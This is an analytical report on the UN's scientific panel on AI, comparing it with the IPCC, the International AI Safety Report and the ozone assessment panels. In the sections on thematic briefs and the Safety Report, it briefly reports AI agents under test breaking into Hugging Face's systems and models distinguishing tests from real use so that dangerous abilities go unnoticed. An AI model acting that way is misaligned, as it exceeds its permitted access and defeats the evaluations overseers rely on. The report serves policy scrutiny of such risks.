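Bengio said at the July briefing that studies of AI's effect on employment take one or two years, while AI keeps improving. At the doubling times in the preliminary report, the software tasks that AI can complete become 11 to 64 times as long in two years. An economist might correctly find that AI had little effect on employment in the year they studied, but that finding could be a poor guide to the effects of the systems firms are buying by the time the paper comes out.

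The UN AI panel can't do much about this delay, because most of it comes before the members start work. Suppose a study takes two years, the panel takes one year to report it, and a government takes two more to pass a law. If the panel halved its part, the total would fall from five years to four and a half. A seven-year cycle would have added far more delay, so governments were right to avoid one. But a panel that already reports yearly has much less to gain from going faster. For evidence that arrives quickly, such as benchmark scores, however, the panel's timetable may be the main source of delay.

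Acting early has drawbacks too. A government that expects mass unemployment might spend heavily on retraining people who would have kept their jobs. Ressa said at the same briefing that policy can fail by waiting for evidence or by acting without it. Bengio advised choosing policies that would work whether AI stalls or speeds up. That is sensible, but it won't settle every case, because some precautions are worthwhile only if AI speeds up.

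Climate policy involves a milder version of the dilemma, since countries have to cut emissions before the worst damage appears. But governments had decades of temperature records and several IPCC assessments before they signed the Paris Agreement. With AI, governments may have to make large decisions based on a few studies and one or two serious incidents.

The members call the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and some of their suggestions would produce evidence sooner. One is to keep measuring how AI systems behave after release, using incident reports, anonymised usage data and user-reported outcomes. Providers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to report serious incidents, and the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already maintain incident databases. Better monitoring would probably help governments more than a second annual report, because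 it would shorten the wait for evidence.

### The report due in July 2026

The UN had announced the panel's "inaugural annual report" for July 2026, but the members published a preliminary report instead. Bengio told the General Assembly in June that there had not been time for a comprehensive report and that the first annual report would follow in 2027, according to the UN transcript. No full annual report had appeared by early December 2026.

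The panel's slow start was the main reason. The General Assembly appointed the members five and a half months after adopting the resolution, which left them less than five months before publication. They agreed on the report's structure and scope at a retreat in Madrid in April and, by Ressa's account, wrote it in about a month and a half. Its figures run to May, which Ressa said "already feels like a while ago".

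The members were right to call the report preliminary, since the alternatives were to miss the Global Dialogue or to present a hurried text as a full assessment. But the panel has not yet produced a full assessment on a normal timetable.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says its next report has to be ready for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, only ten months after the preliminary report. To give outside experts sixteen weeks with the drafts, as the IPCC's two main rounds of review do, the members would need a complete draft by about the new year. This seems possible for a shorter report, but only if they began writing in the autumn.

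A fixed date may also affect what goes into the report. Ressa told the General Assembly that consensus "has a cost". When 40 scientists must agree, "you build toward the center", and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. Ressa therefore asked governments to read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A deadline can strengthen this pull toward the center, because members who run out of time can drop a contested finding or word it vaguely. IPCC authors may be tempted to do the same, but they have years to debate the finding first.

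### The first thematic briefs

The panel was much quicker with its first thematic brief, which it published on 21 September 2026. The brief covered an incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach happened between May and July, according to *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a UN News story republished by Global Issues, so the brief came out seven to twelve weeks after the breach ended. If governments had asked the IPCC for a special report that July, it would have arrived in May 2029 if it had taken as long as the one on 1.5°C.

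By working this fast, the members got the brief to New York in time for the General Assembly's High-Level Week, when world leaders meet. But they issued it as an "advance unedited version", according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). The UN commonly uses this label for documents that still need editing, so it isn't evidence of weak science.

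It is more worrying that the press release mentions no review by outside scientists. Oweke had noted in June that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. Less scrutiny might be acceptable for an update on benchmark scores, but this brief dealt with whether people can keep control of AI, one of the most disputed subjects in the field.

The subject also suited the panel poorly because the panel's job is to review existing research, and researchers can hardly have published much peer-reviewed work on an incident that had ended only weeks earlier. The members partly made up for this by comparing the incident with wider research on AI agents that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

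Despite its short deadline, the brief was in one way more careful than the preliminary report. The members separated what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents, which they had not done clearly in July. They did not predict a severe loss of control, nor did they treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will remain controllable.

They were less careful in the press release, where they said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That is a lot to conclude from one incident, even with other research behind it. They also wrote that the immediate lesson was about overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. An outside reviewer would probably have asked how much of the breach better security would have prevented, and how much came from the way developers train agents.

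Smaller errors also suggested haste. The press release prints one sentence of a quotation from Qinghua Lu, a panel member, twice. UN News then reported that "current firewalls" were unravelling, a much narrower claim than the members had made, since a firewall is a tool that filters network traffic. Corrections rarely reach everyone who read the first version, which is a good reason to check a brief before publication.

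The second brief, in November, was on how countries can build the capacity to use AI. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a page from the UN's innovation network, is dated 20 November, while Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the panel presented its findings on 22 November. The members found that countries can benefit from AI without building the most advanced models, for example by adapting openly available ones to local needs. This finding is useful to many governments, but it was not as urgent as a security breach, so the members could have given outside experts a few weeks to comment.

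The UN co-hosted a summit on AI safety that opened in Barbados on 23 November. Both briefs appeared just before a large meeting, which suggests that the diplomatic calendar influences their timing. Publishing before a meeting makes sense if the aim is to get governments' attention, but it gives the panel's members a reason not to wait for reviewers.

Neither subject was among the examples of future briefs that the members had given in July, which included the environment, child safety and whether rules for AI work. They had said the list was open, and it would have been strange to ignore the Hugging Face incident. But 40 unpaid people have limited time, and each brief on the latest event leaves them less of it for subjects that are important every year.

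### How the panel could be both quick and careful

The European Union told the co-chairs in June that AI was developing too fast for annual reports to keep up. It asked what they would do between reports and suggested nine subjects for briefs. Nine briefs would take almost two years at the rate of two in the five months after the preliminary report.

Some events move too quickly even for briefs. At the launch of the preliminary report, a journalist from Al Jazeera asked about two advanced AI models and said the US government had restored access to them the night before. The panel can't keep up with news like this, and it shouldn't try to, because journalists already cover it.

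The argument for slowing down is based partly on mistakes in the preliminary report, such as references that don't support the sentences they follow. Frequent reports also create more work for readers. Some countries already struggle to find people to review the IPCC's drafts, as the dispute over the Seventh Assessment shows, and a small ministry may not have anyone to read several papers on AI a year.

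The panel can review different subjects at different intervals. Benchmark scores go out of date within months, but studies of employment take a year or two, so a yearly chapter on jobs may contain little new evidence. The members could update their figures on capabilities every few months and examine slower subjects in depth every second or third year. The resolution calls for only one summary report a year, so this schedule would be allowed. The members have promised to update the preliminary report "progressively throughout the year". They should date each change so that governments can tell which version they are quoting.

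They could also get more outside review without much delay, starting with briefs. Five or six specialists could read a short paper in a week. For urgent subjects, the members could publish first, take comments for a month, and then issue a corrected version with a list of changes. An "advance unedited version" already implies that a final one will follow. Another approach is to issue short updates between main reports, as the International AI Safety Report does with its Key Updates.

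AI could also save the members some time. According to the preliminary report, AI assistance has cut the work of screening research papers, or deciding which are relevant enough to read, by roughly 60% in some settings. If screening took up a fifth of the work on an assessment, a 60% saving would reduce the total by only 12%, and people would still have to judge the papers and settle their disagreements. The members caution that such gains depend on human oversight.

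Checking references may be a better use of AI. Current models could compare each sentence with its cited source and flag mismatches for staff to review. This would probably have caught the misnumbered references in the preliminary report. The panel would be relying on products from companies it has to assess, but that risk is small when a person can check each result against the source. The risk would be much larger if members asked the same products to judge how strong the evidence on AI safety is.

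Members also work faster when they meet. Bengio credited the Madrid retreat with the pace of the preliminary report and asked governments to pay for more retreats. A retreat for 40 people costs very little compared with what governments spend on AI, and a second one early in 2027 would let members try to settle their disagreements before the annual report is due.

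## The International AI Safety Report and other international assessments

The UN AI panel covers much of the same subject as the older International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report). The Safety Report reviews research on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, has chaired the Safety Report since it began. Both projects now publish about once a year, and neither lets governments approve its text, so governments might reasonably ask why they need both.

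### How the Safety Report is made

The British government commissioned the Safety Report at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park in November 2023, with support from 28 countries and the European Union. Its initial mandate was only one year, according to Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) in the Carnegie Endowment paper *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. The writers presented an interim version at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025, in time for a summit in Paris, and 96 experts produced it, according to the encyclopedia article *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026, shortly before a summit in India.

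The 2026 edition names 33 writers besides Bengio, including Bommasani and Velasco, who have both written about how scientists could reach a consensus on AI. The AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* describes over 100 experts as the report's authors, but most of them advised the writers or commented on drafts.

The International AI Safety Report lists none of its writers as working for a company that builds leading AI models. Companies take part as reviewers instead, and eighteen commented on the 2026 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This seems a better way to use industry's knowledge than including company employees among the authors, as the UN AI panel does. It still depends on the writers being willing to ignore a company's objections.

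The Safety Report also has a much more developed review process than the UN AI panel, whose members described no outside review of their preliminary report. Specialists read early drafts, and a full draft then goes to government nominees, senior researchers, companies and about 30 civil society groups. The 2026 edition also acknowledges about 70 informal reviewers. The report's senior advisers range from Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, to Arvind Narayanan, a critic of exaggerated claims about AI. This range of views makes it harder to dismiss the report as the work of one camp.

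Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative. These advisers give "technical feedback only", and the writers use it where they think it appropriate. A government can tell the writers that a sentence is wrong, but can't make them delete it. Governments have far less power here than at the IPCC, but more chance to comment on a draft than the resolution gives them at the UN AI panel.

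Advisers who disagree with a report may be able to publish their dissent. Ireland's representative attached a short one to the interim report, expressing concern that its general tone was "excessively negative". The dissent resembles the footnotes that Morse, Trager and Lall later suggested for the UN AI panel, and it did not obviously harm the report.

It is less clear who has the final say if Bengio and the writers disagree. In the 2026 edition, the writing team, led by Bengio, jointly has "full discretion" over the content, but Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for the report. Pouget and colleagues wrote that the British government had given the chair full editorial control over the interim version. A chair with that much power can settle disputes quickly, but readers have to place a lot of trust in one person.

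### What it covers, and the Key Updates

The 2026 International AI Safety Report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups: malicious use, such as cyberattacks; malfunctions, including loss of control; and effects on society as a whole, such as lost jobs. More than a third of the main text is about how companies and governments can manage these risks, though the report doesn't recommend specific policies.

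The International AI Safety Report says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Models were also distinguishing tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing such risks that year, but most of these efforts were voluntary.

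The International AI Safety Report says that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically. This range excludes very little. To make it more useful, the report adds specific scenarios and forecasts based on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. An assessment written with governments would probably struggle to include these, since delegates could argue over every probability.

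Between editions, the team publishes Key Updates, short reports on recent developments. In the foreword to the First Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio (2025) explained that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". That update, from October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for biological risks, cybersecurity and the oversight of AI. The second covered technical safeguards and risk management. In its foreword, Bengio described better techniques for training safer models and monitoring their outputs, but said it was often uncertain how well current measures prevented harm.

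The Second Key Update came out on 25 November 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Second key update*, 2025). Both updates therefore appeared late in the year, and for about nine months readers had only the January edition. The UN AI panel was faster in 2026, publishing its first thematic brief less than three months after the preliminary report. A Key Update might still be the better model for a brief on a subject that isn't urgent, since it can cover a whole area of research instead of one event.

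### How far the UN AI panel relies on the Safety Report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists the 2026 Safety Report twice among the 386 references in its preliminary report, apparently by mistake, and the First Key Update once. The panel cites these entries in at least eight places. These are a small share of the report's citations, but some support central ideas.

The UN AI panel's members cite the Safety Report most importantly for the "evidence dilemma". They also cite it when they write that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", and when they call the existing instruments for governing AI fragmented and insufficient. Other citations concern recent technical progress, AI whose behaviour diverges from human goals, and the misuse of models that anyone can download. They cite the First Key Update when they write that AI could help people create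 biological threats.

The UN AI panel's preliminary report doesn't cite the Safety Report in its chapters on education and agriculture, the economy, human rights, or culture and child safety. The panel's members borrowed part of their account of advanced AI from the Safety Report and did the rest of the work themselves.

The two bodies also share people. UN AI panel members Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are senior advisers to the Safety Report, and Bengio and colleagues list Balaraman Ravindran, another panel member, as an author. Bengio founded Mila, a Montreal research institute that provides 5 of the 14 named staff in the Safety Report's secretariat. According to Mila, several people from its community also contributed to the preliminary report.

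This isn't improper, since the same experts are likely to be asked to do both jobs. But a government that reads the same warning in both reports shouldn't treat it as two independent findings. If the Safety Report's writers misjudged how hard it is to test advanced AI, the UN AI panel could easily have repeated their mistake.

### The IPCC, the UN AI panel and the Safety Report compared

| | IPCC | UN AI panel | Safety Report |
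|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | UN Environment Programme and World Meteorological Organization | UN General Assembly | British government, after the Bletchley summit |
| Members | 195 governments | 40 individual experts | None; a chair and 33 writers, with advisers from 29 countries and 3 organisations |
| Appointment | Bureaus choose the authors, mainly from nominations | The Secretary-General proposes a list; the General Assembly appoints | Governments and organisations nominate advisers but not writers |
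| Approval | Governments approve summaries line by line and accept full volumes | The members, by "broad consensus" | The writers and chair |
| Timetable | Five to seven years for a full assessment, with special reports in between | Yearly, plus thematic briefs | Roughly yearly so far, plus Key Updates |
| Scope | Climate science, impacts, adaptation and mitigation | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities and emerging risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage them |

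The UN AI panel's approval process and timetable are closer to the Safety Report's than to the IPCC's. The panel resembles the IPCC mainly in its breadth and its connection to the UN.

Even the difference in breadth is smaller than the table suggests, because the UN AI panel's members describe general-purpose AI as the main topic of their preliminary report. They cover it across many more parts of life than the Safety Report does, but in less depth. The preliminary report's main text is 36 pages long, while the Safety Report's is about 130 pages on fewer subjects, including about eight on loss of control alone.

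The UN's strongest advantage is its universal membership. All 193 member states can question the UN AI panel's co-chairs and vote on its future, whereas only 29 nominated an adviser to the 2026 Safety Report. Three of those 29 are in Africa: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition that includes technology companies, welcomed the UN AI panel for this reason. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) contrasted it with a G7 meeting in June 2026, where heads of state sat with technology executives while everyone else watched.

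The contrast is fair to the G7 but would be less fair to the Safety Report, whose advisory panel includes nominees from China, India, Indonesia and Brazil. The most important absence is the United States, which voted against the UN AI panel and nominated nobody to the advisory panel for the 2026 Safety Report. Neither therefore has the formal support of the country where most leading AI companies are based, although American researchers and companies contribute to both.

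### Other bodies that assess AI

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is one of several other organisations that assess parts of the subject or supply evidence about it. It grew out of France and Canada's original plan for an international panel, and it carries out research projects meant to connect theory with practice. In 2024, soon after the OECD absorbed it, its members were 28 countries and the European Union. The UN AI panel's preliminary report mentions an "OECD–general purpose AI partnership", which is probably the same body with its abbreviation spelled out wrongly.

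The UN Secretary-General also has a Scientific Advisory Board, which advises on science and technology. In March 2026 it published a brief on AI deception that the UN AI panel's members cite. The board can explain a single problem to UN leaders, but AI is only one of its many subjects.

The International Panel on the Information Environment is an independent organisation of researchers who study threats to the world's information, such as disinformation and manipulation. Its name resembles the IPCC's, but unlike the IPCC it has no member governments. The UN AI panel cites the organisation's 2024 survey of experts in its chapter on human rights, information and democracy.

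National AI safety institutes do a different job, since they can test AI models themselves, producing evidence for others to assess. Pouget and colleagues counted ten countries, plus the European Union, that by August 2024 had committed to setting one up. The institutes have formed a network, but most countries don't have an institute. Britain's, now called the AI Security Institute, also houses most of the Safety Report's secretariat.

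The UN AI panel's members call other assessments "valuable but limited by geographical mandate, sectoral perspective or lack of continuity", though they don't name the Safety Report in this passage. Lack of continuity is probably the fairest criticism of the report, given its short initial mandate and its dependence on one government. But the UN AI panel's continuity isn't assured either, since the General Assembly could end the panel after 2027.

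### Whether governments need both reports

After a workshop in July 2024, Pouget and colleagues argued for dividing the work among several bodies, because no single body could be inclusive, quick and scientifically rigorous at once. They thought involving every country would slow a report down and widen its scope so much that it would cover advanced AI too thinly. Relying on peer-reviewed research would exclude the newest information, much of which belongs to companies.

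The paper therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad assessment of AI's risks and benefits every few years, and governments would help write it, as they do at the IPCC. Agreeing on the text would be slow, but governments would be more likely to accept the result. Independent academics outside the UN would publish a narrower report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year. The Safety Report most closely resembles this second report, and the writing group for its 2026 edition includes two of the paper's 24 authors, Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer.

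Governments departed from the plan for the UN by creating a panel of scientists who report every year without needing governments' approval. Pouget and colleagues had warned against a purely scientific process at the UN, which they thought could dilute the material on risks without winning the political support that comes from involving governments.

The worry about dilution looks wrong so far. Tucker and colleagues criticised the preliminary report for giving too much attention to catastrophic risk, and the UN AI panel devoted its first thematic brief to loss of control. The worry about political support is harder to judge after one report, but the panel clearly hasn't satisfied everyone, since the United States voted against it at the start.

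This choice weakened the case for two reports, which was partly that one would be slow and political and the other quick and scientific. Both are now quick and scientific, so the remaining argument for having two is that they cover different subjects.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable AI, partly to complement the UN AI panel. It dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition had covered. The 2026 edition came out in the same month as the panel's appointment, when nobody knew what the panel would write about.

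The UN AI panel did cover bias, privacy and the environment, but it mentioned copyright only in passing. As a result, neither report fully covers a subject that matters to publishers, artists and AI companies.

The Safety Report has a section on chemical and biological weapons. The UN AI panel's mandate excludes military AI, so its members treat chemical and biological misuse as outside their scope to the extent that it concerns the military domain. The panel's preliminary report gives a lot of attention to fair access to computing power and data. This topic has no section of its own in the Safety Report, although India's technology minister called for such access in a foreword.

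The thematic brief on loss of control fits this division less well. In the accompanying press release, the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions had come together: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Pouget and colleagues wanted the International AI Safety Report to provide this kind of technical analysis, and it could have appeared in a Key Update.

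The UN AI panel still had a reason to write the brief. Its members found that a failure in one place could spread across borders, and suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security. Most governments have no adviser on the Safety Report, and they may take such a warning more seriously from a body they helped to create. But the next brief on advanced AI could start from the Safety Report's analysis and concentrate on what it means for countries that don't build these systems.

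A merger would go further, since scientists such as Bengio would have one report to write instead of two and the technical work would gain the UN's universality. Pouget and colleagues thought the UN could run both kinds of assessment, but doubted that the UN could match the depth of a specialised body or the expertise of the British institute's staff. They also feared that political arguments over one report would affect the other. However, they conceded that if only one process were possible, a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the most viable option.

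Merging the Safety Report with the UN AI panel seems unwise for now. It would draw the report into the General Assembly's disputes and make both assessments depend on the same review. If governments then ended the panel, they would lose the report too.

The bodies could also become rivals, and their publicity already hints at this. The United Nations called the preliminary report "the first global, independent scientific assessment" of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The first full Safety Report had come out 17 months earlier, so the UN's claim holds only if "global" and "opportunities" are what distinguish its report. In his foreword to the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio calls it "the most rigorous assessment" of AI capabilities, risks and risk management available. Open hostility is unlikely because Bengio leads both bodies, but they still compete for experts' time and ministers' attention.

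Some rivalry would be useful because two teams that studied the same question separately could catch each other's mistakes, and where they disagreed, governments would learn that the evidence was uncertain. This works only if the teams are reasonably independent. Sharing a chair, advisers and staff makes coordination easier but makes agreement between the reports less informative.

Pouget and colleagues recognised a similar tension. They suggested a memorandum in which the UN would formally ask for the yearly technical report, along with joint events, shared experts and observer seats for each body at the other. They warned against making either report wait for the other, and against pressure to make the findings match. Formal links may not be necessary. The Stern Review, a 2006 British government study of the economics of climate change, influenced the UN's work because people found it useful.

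The UN AI panel's preliminary report describes no formal arrangement with the Safety Report. The panel's members want "more sustained processes" for discussion between AI developers, governments and scientists, and suggest that the UN could host them alongside existing forums such as the network of safety institutes. This would help these groups talk, but it wouldn't settle which team assesses what. The two teams could settle that more simply by publishing a list each year of the subjects they plan to cover. Such a list would have exposed the gap on copyright. The UN AI panel could also ask some of the Safety Report's reviewers to read its drafts. It seems short of economists, for example, while the Safety Report has Daron Acemoglu as a senior adviser and had David Autor and Anton Korinek as informal reviewers.

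Neither body has solved the problem of getting information from companies. Pouget and colleagues proposed trusted intermediaries, perhaps the safety institutes, that would collect confidential data and remove sensitive details before passing it to scientists. One intermediary could serve both reports, which would be easier for companies than answering two sets of requests.

The Safety Report also lacks the permanent international home that Pouget and colleagues wanted for it. They considered three hosts:

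- The OECD has the most experience of producing yearly expert reports, but its members are mostly rich countries, and China is not among them.
- The International Science Council, which brings together scientific organisations from around the world, is more independent and inclusive, but often gets its funding one project at a time.
- The network of safety institutes has the closest links to AI developers, but was new and represented few countries.

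No other host was an obvious choice, and the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report stayed with the British institute. Nine of the 14 people in the report's secretariat work for the institute, and the British Crown owns the copyright. If a future British government lost interest, the UN AI panel would lose one of its best-reviewed sources on advanced AI. The panel's 40 members would then have to cover that subject in much greater depth themselves or leave governments with a less detailed account of it.

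## From report to decision: what governments do with an assessment

No rule requires governments to act on the Safety Report or on reports by the IPCC or the UN AI panel. Governments have still put IPCC findings into treaties, usually because they were already negotiating and needed the science. The UN AI panel has no such negotiation to inform.

### Advice without a recommendation

An assessment is policy-relevant if it helps someone make a decision, and non-prescriptive if it leaves the decision to them. Authors can usually achieve both with conditional statements, such as "if a government wants this result, it will need to take that step." They judge whether the step leads to the result and leave governments to decide whether the result justifies taking the step.

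In the summary of the Sixth Assessment's synthesis report, governments approved the sentence "Limiting human-caused global warming requires net zero CO2 emissions." The sentence states a physical fact and doesn't prescribe a policy, although it sounds like an instruction. Warming depends on the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted, so it continues until they stop adding to that total. A government could accept this and still decide to live with more warming. The sentence also doesn't favour nuclear power over wind, or taxes over bans.

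The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses the same form in its preliminary report: "Realizing the full benefits of AI while minimizing its risks requires good governance." This is nearly true by definition, because few people would call governance good if it wasted AI's benefits or let its risks grow. The sentence avoids prescribing a policy, but it also doesn't help anyone choose one.

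Later in the same paragraph, the members write that using AI safely in education and mental health requires "policies to incentivize equitable access and reward innovation". This is much closer to a recommendation, because the members are choosing the goals as well as the means.

The way authors describe a subject can also influence policy, even if they recommend nothing. Salvaggio worries that governments will copy the panel's definition of AI, which leaves out the people who build it, and so write rules that overlook those people's responsibility. Governments also sometimes present a policy judgment as a scientific finding. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, they cited "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C, although the IPCC had never recommended a limit.

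The UN AI panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). But Bengio has recommended policies when giving his own views. In September he urged the UN Security Council to support international agreements on safer AI and a shared system for reporting AI incidents, according to *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (Xinhua, 2026). *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for governments to license the most advanced AI.

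Members serve in a personal capacity and are entitled to their own opinions. However, Xinhua introduced Bengio as the panel's co-chair, and few readers will separate his opinions from that role. The IPCC has had the same problem. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council noted criticism of IPCC leaders who had seemed to advocate particular policies, and recommended guidelines on who could speak for the organisation and how. The UN AI panel could use similar guidelines.

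### How IPCC findings entered climate treaties

The IPCC began with a more prescriptive job than the UN AI panel has now. In December 1988 the General Assembly asked it for a review "and recommendations", including on what a future climate convention might contain. The IPCC finished its First Assessment in August 1990, and four months later the General Assembly opened negotiations on a convention. Governments adopted the text in May 1992 and began signing it in Rio de Janeiro that June.

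Governments accepted that climate change was a problem more readily than they accepted the emissions cuts implied by the IPCC's findings. The IPCC's scientists had calculated that holding carbon dioxide and other long-lived gases at their 1990 concentrations would mean cutting emissions by more than 60% immediately. Under the 1992 climate convention, developed countries only had to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, partly because the United States opposed binding targets. Governments also promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate without defining the word, which was reasonable because how much danger to accept isn't a scientific question.

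Later assessments fed into further agreements:

| IPCC assessment | What governments agreed afterwards |
|---|---|
| First, 1990 | The climate convention, 1992 |
| Second, 1995 | The Kyoto Protocol, with binding targets for developed countries, 1997 |
| Fifth, 2013–14 | The Paris Agreement, 2015 |
| Sixth, 2021–23 | The outcome of the first global stocktake, Dubai, 2023 |

The connection between the IPCC's reports and the Paris Agreement is fairly well documented, although the order of events alone doesn't prove that the reports caused the agreements. Between 2013 and 2015, IPCC authors and other experts met negotiators in a series of sessions to discuss whether 2°C was an adequate limit. The organisers' final report rejected the idea that warming of up to 2°C was safe. In Paris, governments agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Small island states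 had already campaigned for 1.5°C for years, and the scientists made that goal harder to dismiss.

Governments borrowed most directly from the IPCC in the Dubai decision. They copied its figures for limiting warming to 1.5°C, which are emissions cuts of 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035, compared with 2019. This was easy because the IPCC had expressed its finding in the same units as their targets.

### A treaty first: the ozone panels

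To protect the ozone layer, by contrast, governments signed a treaty before setting up its regular scientific assessments. They signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica and before researchers had settled what caused it. The protocol committed them to review its controls at least every four years, using assessments by expert panels.

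Three panels now provide this advice. One covers the atmosphere, another covers the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and the third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, covers technology and costs. This third panel is the least like the IPCC. Its experts include people from industry, who know whether a replacement refrigerant works. They answer specific questions from governments and sometimes make recommendations, such as how much of the pesticide methyl bromide a country should be allowed to keep using under an exemption.

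Governments don't approve the reports of the Montreal Protocol's assessment panels line by line. They can respond to the reports quickly because they can tighten limits on chemicals the protocol already covers without ratifying a new treaty. In 1987 they agreed to halve the use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries up to 1996. Countries have now eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals under the protocol. In the 2022 assessment, scientists expected the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

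AI resembles CFCs in one useful way: a few companies make most of the product. But CFC makers could develop and sell substitutes, and nobody has a harmless substitute for highly capable AI. Governments could also measure CFCs in tonnes, and the United States wanted a treaty. Governments could most easily copy the ozone model's practice of asking experts specific questions. They could start now, because the UN AI panel's members have said they are ready to take on "new tasks as set by Member States".

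### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN AI panel's main audience is the Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 4,200 participants from over 170 countries. The higher figures may include people who registered but didn't come. Both country counts fall short of the "193 nations" that Guterres described in his opening speech, according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*.

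Bengio and Ressa presented the preliminary report on the first morning. Bengio stressed that developers have no technical guarantee that AI will follow human instructions. Ressa cited three cases from the report: a medical mistranslation, a 27-year-old flaw that an AI model found in a highly secure operating system, and the death of a 14-year-old after months of conversation with a chatbot. Bengio told the delegates that recommending policies "will be your role to play", then added, as a personal opinion, that governments needed to "wake up".

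Guterres was much more specific. He proposed a child safety pledge, under which companies would test any AI system that children could use, with independent oversight. He also wanted common standards for the most advanced AI and a global fund for skills, data and computing power. UN News (2026) reported that he had told governments "do not wait" at the report's launch a few days earlier. Delegates could easily have attributed some of Guterres's proposals to the scientists.

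The consultations before the meeting drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, according to Tanner and colleagues. Most other groups put safety first. The panel's second thematic brief, in November, was on capacity-building. The members may have chosen that subject in response to governments, which is a large part of being policy-relevant, or they may have had other reasons.

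The Dialogue's own co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging:

- AI has great promise, but countries must weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access
- gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI
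- human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life
- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone

The emphasis on capacity over mere access matches a finding in the preliminary report, but developing countries had argued much the same for years, so it's hard to credit the panel for it. The list also leaves out the panel's central warning, that safeguards can't keep up with AI's capabilities, which was probably the most important thing for governments to take from the report.

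Experts at a Brookings discussion later in July had mixed views of the meeting. Several thought the panel's report had helped move the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building to safety and security, and more than one saw an opening for developing countries to shape AI governance. Others found the talks too abstract. Both views seem right, because two days of speeches among thousands of people can introduce a report, but negotiators need longer to work through it, as they did with the IPCC's authors before Paris.

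### What governments have done since July

There is little sign yet that any government has based a law or other decision on the UN AI panel's work. Five months is too short a time to hold this against the panel, especially since its July report was preliminary. The General Assembly acted on the IPCC's First Assessment within four months, but it had requested that report with a convention in mind. No UN negotiation on an AI treaty depends on the panel's findings. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature in 2024, before the panel existed, and that treaty gives the panel no role.

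The panel's work came closest to a decision on 23 September, when France brought the risks of advanced AI to the Security Council. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), this was the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The panel had published its brief on the Hugging Face breach two days earlier, and Bengio spoke at the meeting. The brief was part of the background, but so was the breach itself, which governments would have heard about without the panel.

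Unlike the Global Dialogue, the Security Council can impose obligations on every UN member, but the United States has a veto there. The US representative, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, warned the meeting that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In February, AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) had quoted him rejecting such governance outright. His later wording leaves a little more room for talks, but the policy appears to be the same.

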